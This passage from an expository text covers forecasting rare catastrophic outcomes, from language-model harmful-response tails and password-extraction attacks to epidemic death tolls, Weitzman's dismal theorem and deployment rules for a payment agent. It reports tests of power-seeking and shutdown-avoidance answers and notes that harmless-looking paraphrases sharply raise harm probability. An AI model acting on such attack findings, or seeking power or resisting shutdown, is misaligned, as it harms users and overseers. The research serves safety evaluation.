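The main experiment used requests for dangerous technical information on 19 topics. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries per topic. To save computation, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer to each query, instead of sampling many responses. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

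They compared the line with a lognormal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of 10.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
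| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest p, the line was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Many of these misses would have had little practical effect because the probabilities were tiny. The average absolute error was below 0.02.

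The comparison also doesn't show that an exponential tail is the right shape. The baseline uses every score and the line uses only ten, so the line may do better because it ignores ordinary queries. Curves fitted to all the Danish fires did poorly for the same reason. Both methods also imply the same type of tail, since a normal distribution of scores has ξ = 0 in the limit too.

When forecasting for 10,000 queries, the line did slightly worse than the baseline with 100 test queries (2.15 against 2.10) but much better with 1,000 (1.29 against 2.03). The top ten of 100 queries are a tenth of the sample, which is too large a share to count as a tail.

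In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The method correctly predicted whether the highest p would pass 0.5 in 75% of cases. Another experiment asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The method's average error for the highest p was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had raised p above 0.5, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model would do when it can act freely.

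The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line a million-fold, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when a query fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model after its release.

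### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why the line goes wrong. For the highest score in deployment, they show that

forecast − actual score = noise + curvature − missing inputs + a remainder

- Noise comes from estimating how rare the top test scores are from their ranks alone. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from scale. With ten scores it makes the forecast too high on average, because the top scores are usually rarer than their ranks suggest.
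- Curvature depends on the model. If the tail of the scores is lighter than exponential, the forecast is too high. If it is heavier, the forecast is too low.
- Missing inputs are rare, dangerous kinds of query that appear in deployment but not in the test. They make the forecast too low.

The noise term may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high about two-thirds of the time. Missing inputs are more worrying because nothing in the test reveals them. If one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. Fitting a better curve to the test results won't help if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

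Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real prompts, using toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each message by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The behaviour is mild and the prompts come from one dataset, but these results are a serious reason for caution about the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic by giving one language model a single instruction, so their test and deployment sets were probably much more alike than a test set and real traffic would be.

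### Training a model to be forecastable

Since the shape of the tail is a property of the model, Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, made the forecast, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of leaking a secret rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the parts of each training update that would raise a risk score.

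The new training method was tested in two artificial settings. In the first, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. The new method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords, compared with less than 6-fold for ordinary safety training. In the second, an agent crossed a grid with rare traps. The new method cut the error 14-fold, while simply training the agent to perform better cut it 15-fold. The new method did better only when a further statistical correction was applied to both, with a 52-fold reduction against 26-fold.

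Training reduced the forecast error partly by shrinking the tail rather than straightening it. It lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 powers of ten, and even a poor forecast has a small error when all the scores bunch together. In a harder version of the password game, the main method cut the error 185-fold, but after Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the reduced spread, the error was about five times larger than before training. They regard this adjustment as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure, but it suggests that the line described the tail's shape no better than before training.

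A gentler method that limits changes to the model improved the forecasts by factors of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, and most of that gain remained after the adjustment in both cases. This result is more convincing for a developer who wants to forecast an existing model's behaviour. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores covered only the first word or so of a reply. Training against a score can also teach a model to misbehave in ways the score doesn't measure, so the paper recommends checking with measurements not used in training.

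### Rare responses to the same query

All these forecasts need an estimate of p for each query, which takes a lot of computation when p is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a test with one response per request can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely next word at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74% produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

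To estimate p without so many samples, they used importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues had used for agents. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled responses from that, and corrected for the change:

estimate of p = average of h(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is its probability under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular harmful response, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a p of about 10^(−4) from 500 samples. Direct sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful responses in 500 samples.

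These estimates could replace the single fixed answer that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on, but they require access to the model's weights and a second model to classify responses as harmful or not.

Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request, the estimated p for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10^(−12) to 0.0015 after a harmless-looking paraphrase. A test that uses only one wording of each request could easily miss the most dangerous version.

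Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst query in a new set, but without extrapolating the tail. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The forecasts were accurate but easy to make. The new set was only 2.3 times as large as the old one and paraphrased the same 309 requests, so nearly every request appeared in both. The formula also assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst query in the test, because F equals 1 beyond that point. The straight-line method can forecast beyond that point, but only by assuming a shape for the tail.

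### A failure probability is not a loss

These studies examine the tails of failure probabilities, which always have a finite mean and variance because a probability can't exceed 1. The power law that Jones and colleagues describe relates −ln p to the number of queries, and its exponent is unrelated to the α of financial losses.

The query most likely to cause a failure may not contribute the most to the expected loss. A query with failure probability p = 0.5 and a cost of $100 contributes $50, while a query with p = 0.0001 and a cost of $10 million contributes $1,000. Ranking by p would put the second query far below the first.

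*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring severity by estimating the probability that a response uses more than a given amount of computing resources, for ten open-weight and two frontier models. The method moves towards more severe responses in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities, so four stages that each keep the worst 10% reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This measures the size of a loss, but computing one response usually costs much less than an agent could lose by deleting a database or paying the wrong supplier. The probabilities also apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, not to the prompts users send.

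Severity matters because two models can fail equally often but cause different losses. Suppose models A and B each fail once in a million tasks and perform 20 million tasks a year, so a perfect forecast of failure probability would be the same for both. Their failures cost at least $10,000, as in the running example, but α is 3 for model A and 0.8 for model B.

| | Model A (α = 3) | Model B (α = 0.8) |
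|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a loss above $1 million in a year | 1 in 50,000 | 39% |
| Chance of a loss above $100 million in a year | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 80 |
| Expected yearly loss | $300,000 | infinite |

A developer would have to make model B fail about 25,000 times less often to bring its chance of a million-dollar loss down to model A's.

Knowing only the severity tails isn't enough either. If model B failed once in a trillion tasks, its chance of a million-dollar loss in a year would be about 1 in 2 million, well below model A's. The expected loss, when finite, is also proportional to the failure rate. If the failure rate were off by 1.3 powers of ten, the average error in the forecasts of at least one harmful response, the expected loss would be wrong by a factor of 20.

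In principle, testers could apply the straight-line method directly to losses by running agents in simulated companies, putting a dollar value on the damage, and using the logarithm of the loss as the score. If losses had a power-law tail, the line would have a slope of −α, much as in the rank regression that Eling and colleagues used for cyber losses. The result would depend on how realistic the simulated companies were and on the values testers assigned to the companies' data. Ten losses would also be far too few to estimate α.

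## Epidemic deaths and the estimation of an unstable mean

Even if testers collected thousands of losses instead of ten, their average might not be a usable estimate of the expected loss. Estimates of epidemic deaths have the same problem, and researchers have argued about it in public. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) concluded that α for epidemic deaths is below 1 and that the average of past death tolls underestimates the expected toll. They replaced that average with a shadow mean calculated from a fitted tail and an assumed maximum.

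### How averages behave under a power law

In the running example with α = 1.2, the true mean is $60,000. About a quarter of that comes from losses above $10 million, which make up only one loss in 4,000. A list of 100 losses therefore has a 97.5% chance of containing none of them. When one does appear, it adds at least $100,000 to the average. Overestimates and underestimates balance out over many lists, but an analyst with only one list will probably underestimate the mean.

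For α between 1 and 2, the chance that the average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α (83% at α = 1.2) as the list gets longer. The table gives the median result for lists of different lengths. We calculated these medians from the stable distributions, which replace the normal distribution as the limit for sums of losses with infinite variance.

| Number of losses | Median average, α = 1.2 | Median average, α = 0.8 |
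|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| 10,000 | $51,000 | $550,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $56,000 | $1.8 million |
| True mean | $60,000 | infinite |

At α = 1.2 the sample average converges to the true mean, but the gap between them after n losses shrinks only as n^(1/α − 1), or n^(−1/6). Halving the gap takes 64 times as many losses, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. At α = 0.8 the average keeps growing as losses are added, so it mostly reflects how much data the analyst has collected.

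Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) report in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that when α is about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. They suggest treating any quantity with α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and the mean is finite over much of the range below it.

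Other features of the distribution are much easier to estimate. At α = 0.8, about 2.5% of losses exceed $1 million, and a sample of 1,000 losses would give an estimate of that share with a standard error of half a percentage point. Taleb and colleagues agree that such probabilities are easier to forecast but consider them nearly useless for managing risk, because a small error in a tail probability can mean a huge monetary error.

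### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for 39% of the total, and without it the average would be 3.0 million.

One check tracked the ratio of the largest observation to the sum of all observations so far. If the mean is finite, this ratio falls towards zero as data accumulate. It did not here, but 72 observations may be too few to show a slow decline.

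Cirillo and Taleb then used the peaks-over-threshold method with a threshold of about 200,000 deaths, which 25 of the 72 epidemics met or exceeded. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses and estimated ξ = 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so α was about 0.62. Moving ξ two standard errors either way gives a range for α of 0.38 to 1.7. They acknowledge that with more data the estimated mean might be finite, but say the variance would probably still be infinite.

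To test whether errors in the historical record could explain the result, they changed every death toll at random by up to 20% and refitted the tail 10,000 times. The estimate of ξ was always above 1. It also stayed high when they removed up to seven epidemics at random. These tests suggest that random errors don't explain the result, but systematic gaps still could, for example if historians tended to record only the worst epidemics.

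### Removing the bound and putting it back

An epidemic can't kill more people than there are, so the true mean death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore call the mean "apparently" infinite. The largest recorded toll is so far below the world's population that the data appear to have no maximum, and a curve fitted to them extends to tolls larger than the population.

Their solution has three steps. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, describe the general method.

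1. Convert each death toll Y into a number Z that has no upper limit.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the large values of Z.
3. Convert the fitted curve back to deaths and calculate its mean.

The conversion in the first step is

Z = L − H · ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

where L is the smallest death toll and H is the largest possible one, here the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. It changes small values very little and stretches values near H without limit.

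| Deaths Y | Converted value Z |
|---|---|
| 137.5 million | 138.7 million |
| 3.85 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 7.6 billion | 33 billion |
| 7.7 billion | infinite |

Since even the Black Death moves by less than 1%, the conversion hardly affects the fit. Its effect comes in the third step, where it prevents the fitted tail from extending beyond H. For epidemics above the threshold u, the shadow mean is

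u + (H − u) · e^s · s^α · Γ(1 − α, s), with s = β/(ξH)

where β is the fitted scale and Γ(a, s) is the integral of t^(a−1)·e^(−t) from s to infinity. When α is below 1 and H is large, the result grows roughly as H^(1−α). At α = 0.62, doubling the maximum raises the mean by about 30%.

Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. Including the smaller epidemics, they get an overall mean of 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

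These figures don't follow from the published parameters. With ξ = 1.62 and β = 1.17 million, the formula gives about 57 million for epidemics above the threshold and about 20 million overall. It gives 20.1 million above the threshold only if β is 0.21 million, a rescaled value that the paper uses for the distribution of all 72 epidemics. If that explains the discrepancy, the sample average is too low by a factor of four rather than by a third.

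The shadow mean is also very imprecise. With β held fixed, moving ξ by one standard error in either direction changes the estimate from 57 million to about 14 million or 150 million. The lower figure is almost the same as the sample average above the threshold, so the data are not enough to determine how far off that average is.

Cirillo and Taleb used the same approach for war deaths in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), where they disputed statistical claims that the world has become more peaceful. They also applied the approach to banks' operational losses, with the bank's capitalisation as the maximum loss.

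### How much the cap matters

The running example shows when the choice of maximum is important. Suppose that no loss can exceed a cap M, and that any loss that would have been larger counts as M. Then

mean = 10,000 + [10,000/(1 − α)] · [(M/10,000)^(1−α) − 1]

| Cap | Expected loss, α = 0.8 | Expected loss, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.75 million | $56,800 |
| $1 trillion | $1.95 million | $58,700 |
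| None | infinite | $60,000 |

At α = 1.2, raising the cap a hundredfold increases the expected loss by about 3%. At α = 0.8, the same change multiplies the expected loss by 2.6, even though only about one loss in 63,000 reaches the lower cap. An analyst with a very good estimate of α could still be unable to state the expected loss without knowing the largest possible loss.

World population is an unusually clear maximum for epidemic deaths. A firm's owners can lose only what the firm is worth, but its customers and other people can lose more, so the maximum depends on whose losses the analyst counts. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of a reinsurer whose contracts each have a limit. If many contracts cover the same source of risk, the reinsurer's maximum loss is much higher than any one limit.

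The estimated mean also depends on how the analyst applies the cap. For the epidemic fit, discarding everything beyond 7.7 billion deaths and rescaling the rest gives a mean of about 39 million above the threshold. Counting larger values as 7.7 billion gives 64 million, and the smooth conversion gives 57 million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer the smooth version because it avoids an abrupt cutoff at the maximum, but smoothness is a mathematical convenience, not evidence about how the worst epidemics end. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that results often vary greatly with the method used to cut off or taper an infinite-mean model.

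### Corral's doubts about the power law

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal explains them at least as well as a power law. A lognormal cut off below 1,000 deaths fitted the whole dataset (p = 0.94). The power law passed the same kind of test only for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, with α = 0.34.

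The fitted α also rose with the threshold, as it does for a lognormal. It was 0.45 with the threshold at about 360,000 deaths and passed 1 at the highest thresholds, where very few epidemics remained. When Corral compared the two distributions directly, he preferred the simpler power law for the 21 largest epidemics but rejected it in favour of the lognormal when he included more epidemics.

Corral simulated samples of 72 from the fitted lognormal to test whether the preference for a power law among the 21 largest values was evidence against a lognormal. The simulated samples also had a power-law-like tail, which contained 23 observations on average. As in the real data, the ratio of the largest value to the sum did not fall to zero. The evidence that Cirillo and Taleb offered for an infinite mean is therefore also what we would expect from a wide lognormal with a finite mean.

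Corral adds that the Hill estimator always returns a positive ξ, so a positive estimate doesn't prove a power law. This is a fair criticism of one of Cirillo and Taleb's plots. Their main estimate came from a generalized Pareto fit, which allows zero and negative values but can still misclassify a lognormal as a power law.

As with the cyber losses, though, switching to a lognormal doesn't make the sample average reliable. With Corral's fitted parameters, the mean for epidemics above 1,000 deaths is more than 20 million, and over half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. If we cap deaths at 7.7 billion, the mean is still about 14 million, nearly three times the sample average. Corral also estimated that an epidemic that had already killed a million people would kill 109 million on average, while the historical average for such epidemics was 21 million.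 He presented this as a mathematical exercise, not a forecast for Covid-19.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect a power law. If each infected person infects one other on average, the simplest model of contagion gives α = 1/2. Corral suggests that control measures could hold large epidemics near that point, because they slow the spread when deaths rise and people relax them when deaths fall. Taleb and colleagues propose another mechanism. If deaths grow as e^(rt) and the growth rate r varies between epidemics with an exponential distribution of rate λ, then

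P(deaths > x) = P(r > ln x / t) = x^(−λ/t)

A light-tailed growth rate can produce a power law in deaths, with α = λ/t. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither establishes the value of α for real epidemics.

### The dispute over point forecasts

In June 2020 the *International Journal of Forecasting* arranged a debate on whether forecasting had failed in the pandemic. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and a lack of validation. One model had predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but there were 896. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single number was the wrong kind of forecast for epidemic deaths, even if it turned out to be correct. According to the International Institute of Forecasters, in *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis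 considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to using single-valued forecasts for decisions at all.

Ioannidis and colleagues called the point-forecast argument a straw man, since serious modellers forecast a whole distribution. They also found "astounding selection bias" in the list of 72 epidemics, which includes none that originated in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV/AIDS. They thought the list might be missing thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths. In the accepted version of their paper, they added that the tail would look less heavy if the middle of the distribution were larger.

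Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory deliberately concentrates on extremes. This is a good reply if the missing outbreaks fall below the threshold of 200,000 deaths, but not if any fall above it. Corral found ten Spanish epidemics with over 10,000 deaths that were not on the list. The Black Death is the only epidemic on the list that began between 735 and 1485.

Applied to the 25 largest epidemics, the Hill estimator gives an α of about 0.4. For the estimate to rise to 1, the record would have to be missing roughly 120 epidemics with 400,000 deaths each. It is hard to rule out that many over 2,500 years, but it is far more than anyone has identified. Counting missing small outbreaks would also lower the average death toll per outbreak without making the largest outbreaks any less likely.

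Taleb and colleagues show that if α is 1 or less and there is no maximum, no amount of data will make the average settle, and that if α is slightly above 1, settling will take too long. They don't show that epidemics have such an α, and their statement that these quantities are "simply not forecastable" is hard to reconcile with the finite shadow mean that two of them had published.

Ioannidis and colleagues show that many forecasts were badly wrong and that the historical data are poor, but better data would not necessarily produce a reliable mean. Their stronger argument is that people learn about a particular epidemic as it develops. Facts about who is at risk can narrow the range of outcomes for that epidemic, even if the average over all epidemics is unstable. The range narrows faster for some epidemics than for others. Cirillo and Taleb's list, from April 2020, puts Covid-19 deaths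 at 133,500, below their threshold. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. That would make Covid-19 the sixth-largest epidemic on the list.

In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Taleb about point forecasts, calling them "close to useless", but added that forecasting a distribution is very hard. He also noted that in April Ioannidis had predicted fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. There had been about 123,000 by the end of June.

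Later evidence supports Gelman's second point. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of three major waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual number less than half the time. These forecasters were predicting an epidemic already under way and got new data every week, so they had far more information than anyone forecasting the average size of future epidemics.

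## Weitzman's dismal theorem and decisions when expected loss diverges

Cost-benefit analysis is unreliable when the expected loss is infinite or depends on an arbitrary maximum. Economists have argued about what to do in that case since Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He was writing about global warming, but the mathematics applies to any risk where past data provide little information about the worst outcomes.

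The mean in the running example is infinite because dollar losses have no maximum. The infinity in Weitzman's theorem arises because the harm from losing one more dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Dollar losses in his model are finite, since nobody can lose more than everything they consume.

### The argument step by step

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is C, and today's consumption is 1. People have constant relative risk aversion, which means that their utility is

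U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η)

where η measures how strongly they dislike risk. One extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η). With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1% of it.

Weitzman asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. The answer is

E[M] = β · E[C^(−η)]

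where β is a discount for the passage of time. He calculates it in four steps.

1. Let Y = ln C be normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. If we know s, then E[M] = β · exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
2. In reality s is unknown, and we have to learn it from n past observations. Before seeing them, we give each value of s a weight of s^(−k), called the prior. A larger k expresses a stronger initial belief that s is small.
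3. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t, whose density is proportional to [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2). Here v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. This density has a power-law tail with α = n + k − 1. (Weitzman counts n + k degrees of freedom, one more than his formula implies.)
4. The expected value of C^(−η) is the integral of e^(−ηy) times that density. As y falls towards minus infinity, the first factor grows exponentially while the second shrinks only as a power of y, so the integral is infinite.

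This happens for any finite number of observations, even if α is 50, because α describes the logarithm of consumption. For large x, the probability that 1/C exceeds x is roughly proportional to (ln x)^(−α), which falls more slowly than any power of x. The tail index of 1/C is therefore zero, and E[C^(−η)] is infinite for every positive η.

### The premise that does the work

A shorter derivation shows that the result depends most on the prior for s, which the analyst chose. For a known s, the formula in step 1 grows as exp(η²s²/2). After n observations, the weight on large values of s falls only as s^(−(n+k)). The exponential grows faster than any power of s, so the average over s is infinite for any finite dataset.

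Weitzman defends his prior by arguing that a decision should not depend on the units of measurement, and only a prior proportional to a power of s meets that condition. He concedes in a footnote that a prior falling faster than any power would make the answer finite, but adds that the answer would then depend on the details of the prior. With normally distributed log consumption, the prior would have to fall faster still, at least about as fast as exp(−η²s²/2).

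The theorem itself puts a floor D under consumption, so that everything stays finite, and then lets the floor fall. Weitzman ties D to a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own extinction:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

Under the dismal theorem, E[M] grows without limit as λ does. For one person, the counterpart of λ is the value of a statistical life, very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. For a whole civilisation, λ is presumably much larger, but nobody knows by how much.

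In Weitzman's numerical example, η is 2, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. People would give up 83% of their consumption to remove that risk. The table extends this to other values of λ. The last two columns are our own illustration of the theorem, with μ = 0, v = 1 and k = 1.

| λ | Floor D | Share of consumption paid to remove the 0.5% risk | E[C^(−2)], 10 observations | E[C^(−2)], 100 observations |
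|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 22 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 69 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 380 | 8 |

If we knew that s was 1, E[C^(−2)] would be about 7.4 in every row. With ten observations, the choice of floor changes the answer 17-fold. With 100, the floor makes no practical difference, even at 10^(−50). The theorem is true in both cases, but it matters for decisions only when we know little about s.

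Weitzman accepts this and argues that climate change is such a case, while asteroid impacts are not, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. His list of other possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems", which he doesn't analyse.

### Nordhaus on the conditions

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty. He developed this argument in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

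One objection is that a heavy tail isn't enough to make the expected loss diverge. If 1/C, rather than its logarithm, has a power-law tail with index a, then E[C^(−η)] is finite as long as a is greater than η. To estimate a, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. His estimates were 4.2 for falls of at least 15% and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail is too light for the theorem, because an index of 3 would require an η of at least 4.

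That threshold is too high. Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of the probability density, but his estimates are exponents of the survival function, and the two differ by 1. An index of 3 requires only η = 3. For the worst declines, the estimate is half a standard error above the η of 2 that Weitzman uses. Nordhaus also warns that his standard errors are too small, since the periods overlap, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The data support a finite answer for ordinary economic disasters, but they don't settle the question for the most severe ones.

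His objection to the utility function is stronger. Suppose that spending $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy the world. With η above 1 and no floor under consumption, the function implies that society should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^(−20), but no society behaves that way or should.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. An asteroid that nobody can deflect may make expected utility infinitely negative, but it does so under every policy, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. The tail can guide a choice only if it differs between the options.

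He uses ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, a limit that would cut off the tail. Weitzman had already replied to this kind of argument by saying that, even with a limit on temperature, nobody knows how much damage that much warming would do.

### Bounded utility and the choice of welfare function

Pindyck (2011) argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility has a limit, its expected value is finite under any distribution. He also shows that a thin tail can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat one.

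The ranking of two risks can depend on the limit placed on marginal utility. Risk A is a 20% chance of losing half of consumption. Risk B is a 2% chance of the same loss, a 0.2% chance of leaving 5% of consumption, a 0.02% chance of leaving 0.5%, and so on without end. With η = 2, expected marginal utility is 1.6 for A and infinite for B. If we limit marginal utility to 100, which it reaches when consumption falls to 10% of its original level, B's expected value falls to about 1.3 and A is more urgent. With a limit of 1,000, B's is 2.1 and B is more urgent.

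So Pindyck is right that the shape of the tail doesn't determine how much to spend. The example also supports Weitzman, because the ranking depends on a limit that data can't determine.

Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups: those that call the theorem irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis, those that challenge the fat tail, and those that challenge the utility function. He finds that bounding each person's utility may not be enough, because some ways of combining individual utilities still make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society. For example, a planner who cares about inequality might add up the logarithms of people's utilities, which fall without limit as utilities fall towards zero.

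Millner also argues that the usual welfare functions are badly suited to catastrophes that change the size of the population. He proposes an alternative based on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. His alternative gives catastrophes less weight in the total. This replaces an arbitrary bound with an ethical judgement that people can debate openly, but they can't derive that judgement from a cost-benefit analysis.

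### Weitzman's answer

*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) mainly defends the theorem by arguing that removing the infinity leaves the problem in place. Any floor, truncation or lighter prior produces a finite number, but the number is sensitive to which one the analyst picks. Weitzman notes that Nordhaus's climate model uses a utility function with constant relative risk aversion and η = 2. If that function is unreliable for extreme outcomes, the model's conclusions about them are unreliable too.

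The assumed damage from heat is just as uncertain. Economists usually multiply consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming and γ is a constant chosen to fit the damage from small temperature changes. Weitzman sees no good reason to extend this formula to high temperatures, and prefers exp(−γT²). If both formulas imply a 2% loss at 2.5°C, the first leaves 43% of consumption at 20°C and the second leaves 27%. With η = 2, marginal utility at 20°C is then two and a half times as high under the second formula.

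Nordhaus suggested that society could learn as it goes and change course if the evidence looked bad. Weitzman doubts this would work for climate change, since about 35% of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century and 20% after a thousand years. His objection is a good one for climate change but doesn't apply to every risk. A firm can switch off an AI agent in minutes, although it can't always undo what the agent has already done.

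Weitzman recommends keeping cost-benefit analysis but running it with many different assumptions about extremes and telling policymakers plainly when the results disagree. Weitzman (2011), in a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, repeated that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities. The basic idea holds up against the criticism better than the theorem does, because the infinity follows from a particular prior and utility function, while the 17-fold range in the table requires only ten observations and an uncertain floor.

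### Four substitutes for unbounded expected loss

Suppose a firm worth $5 million could save $100,000 a year by letting an agent make payments without approval. It expects 0.4 losses a year, with sizes distributed as in the running example at α = 0.8. The expected loss is infinite, so a firm that simply compared costs and benefits would reject the agent however large the saving. The table applies four other decision rules.

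| Rule | Result | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, each loss capped at $5 million | $53,000 a year | deploy |
| Expected loss, each loss capped at $5 billion | $260,000 a year | don't deploy |
| At most a 2% chance of losing over $1 million in a year | about 1% | deploy |
| At most a 0.1% chance of losing over $10 million in a year | about 0.16% | don't deploy |
| Avoid the worst possible outcome | no limit on the loss | don't deploy |
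| Avoid ruin, meaning a loss above $5 million | 0.28% a year, 24% over a century | don't deploy if the exposure continues |

**Bounded loss or utility.** This rule needs a maximum, and when α is below 1 the answer depends heavily on it. In the table, the lower cap includes only what the firm's owners can lose, while the higher cap also includes losses to customers and others. A firm that uses the lower cap ignores about four-fifths of the expected harm included under the higher one, and will take risks whose losses fall on other people.

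**A limit on the probability of a large loss.** The firm chooses a loss limit and a tolerable chance of exceeding it, then estimates one point on the survival function. It doesn't need the mean. But like VaR, this rule ignores how far a loss goes beyond the limit. With a 2% tolerance for losses above $1 million, the firm would reject a 3% chance of losing $1.1 million and accept a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

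Nordhaus describes a way to check such cutoffs. Suppose a building code ignores earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years and therefore keeps buildings 100 metres from a fault. Planners can repeat the analysis with earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance hardly changes, the original cutoff was harmless. If it keeps growing, the tail dominates and there is no optimal distance.

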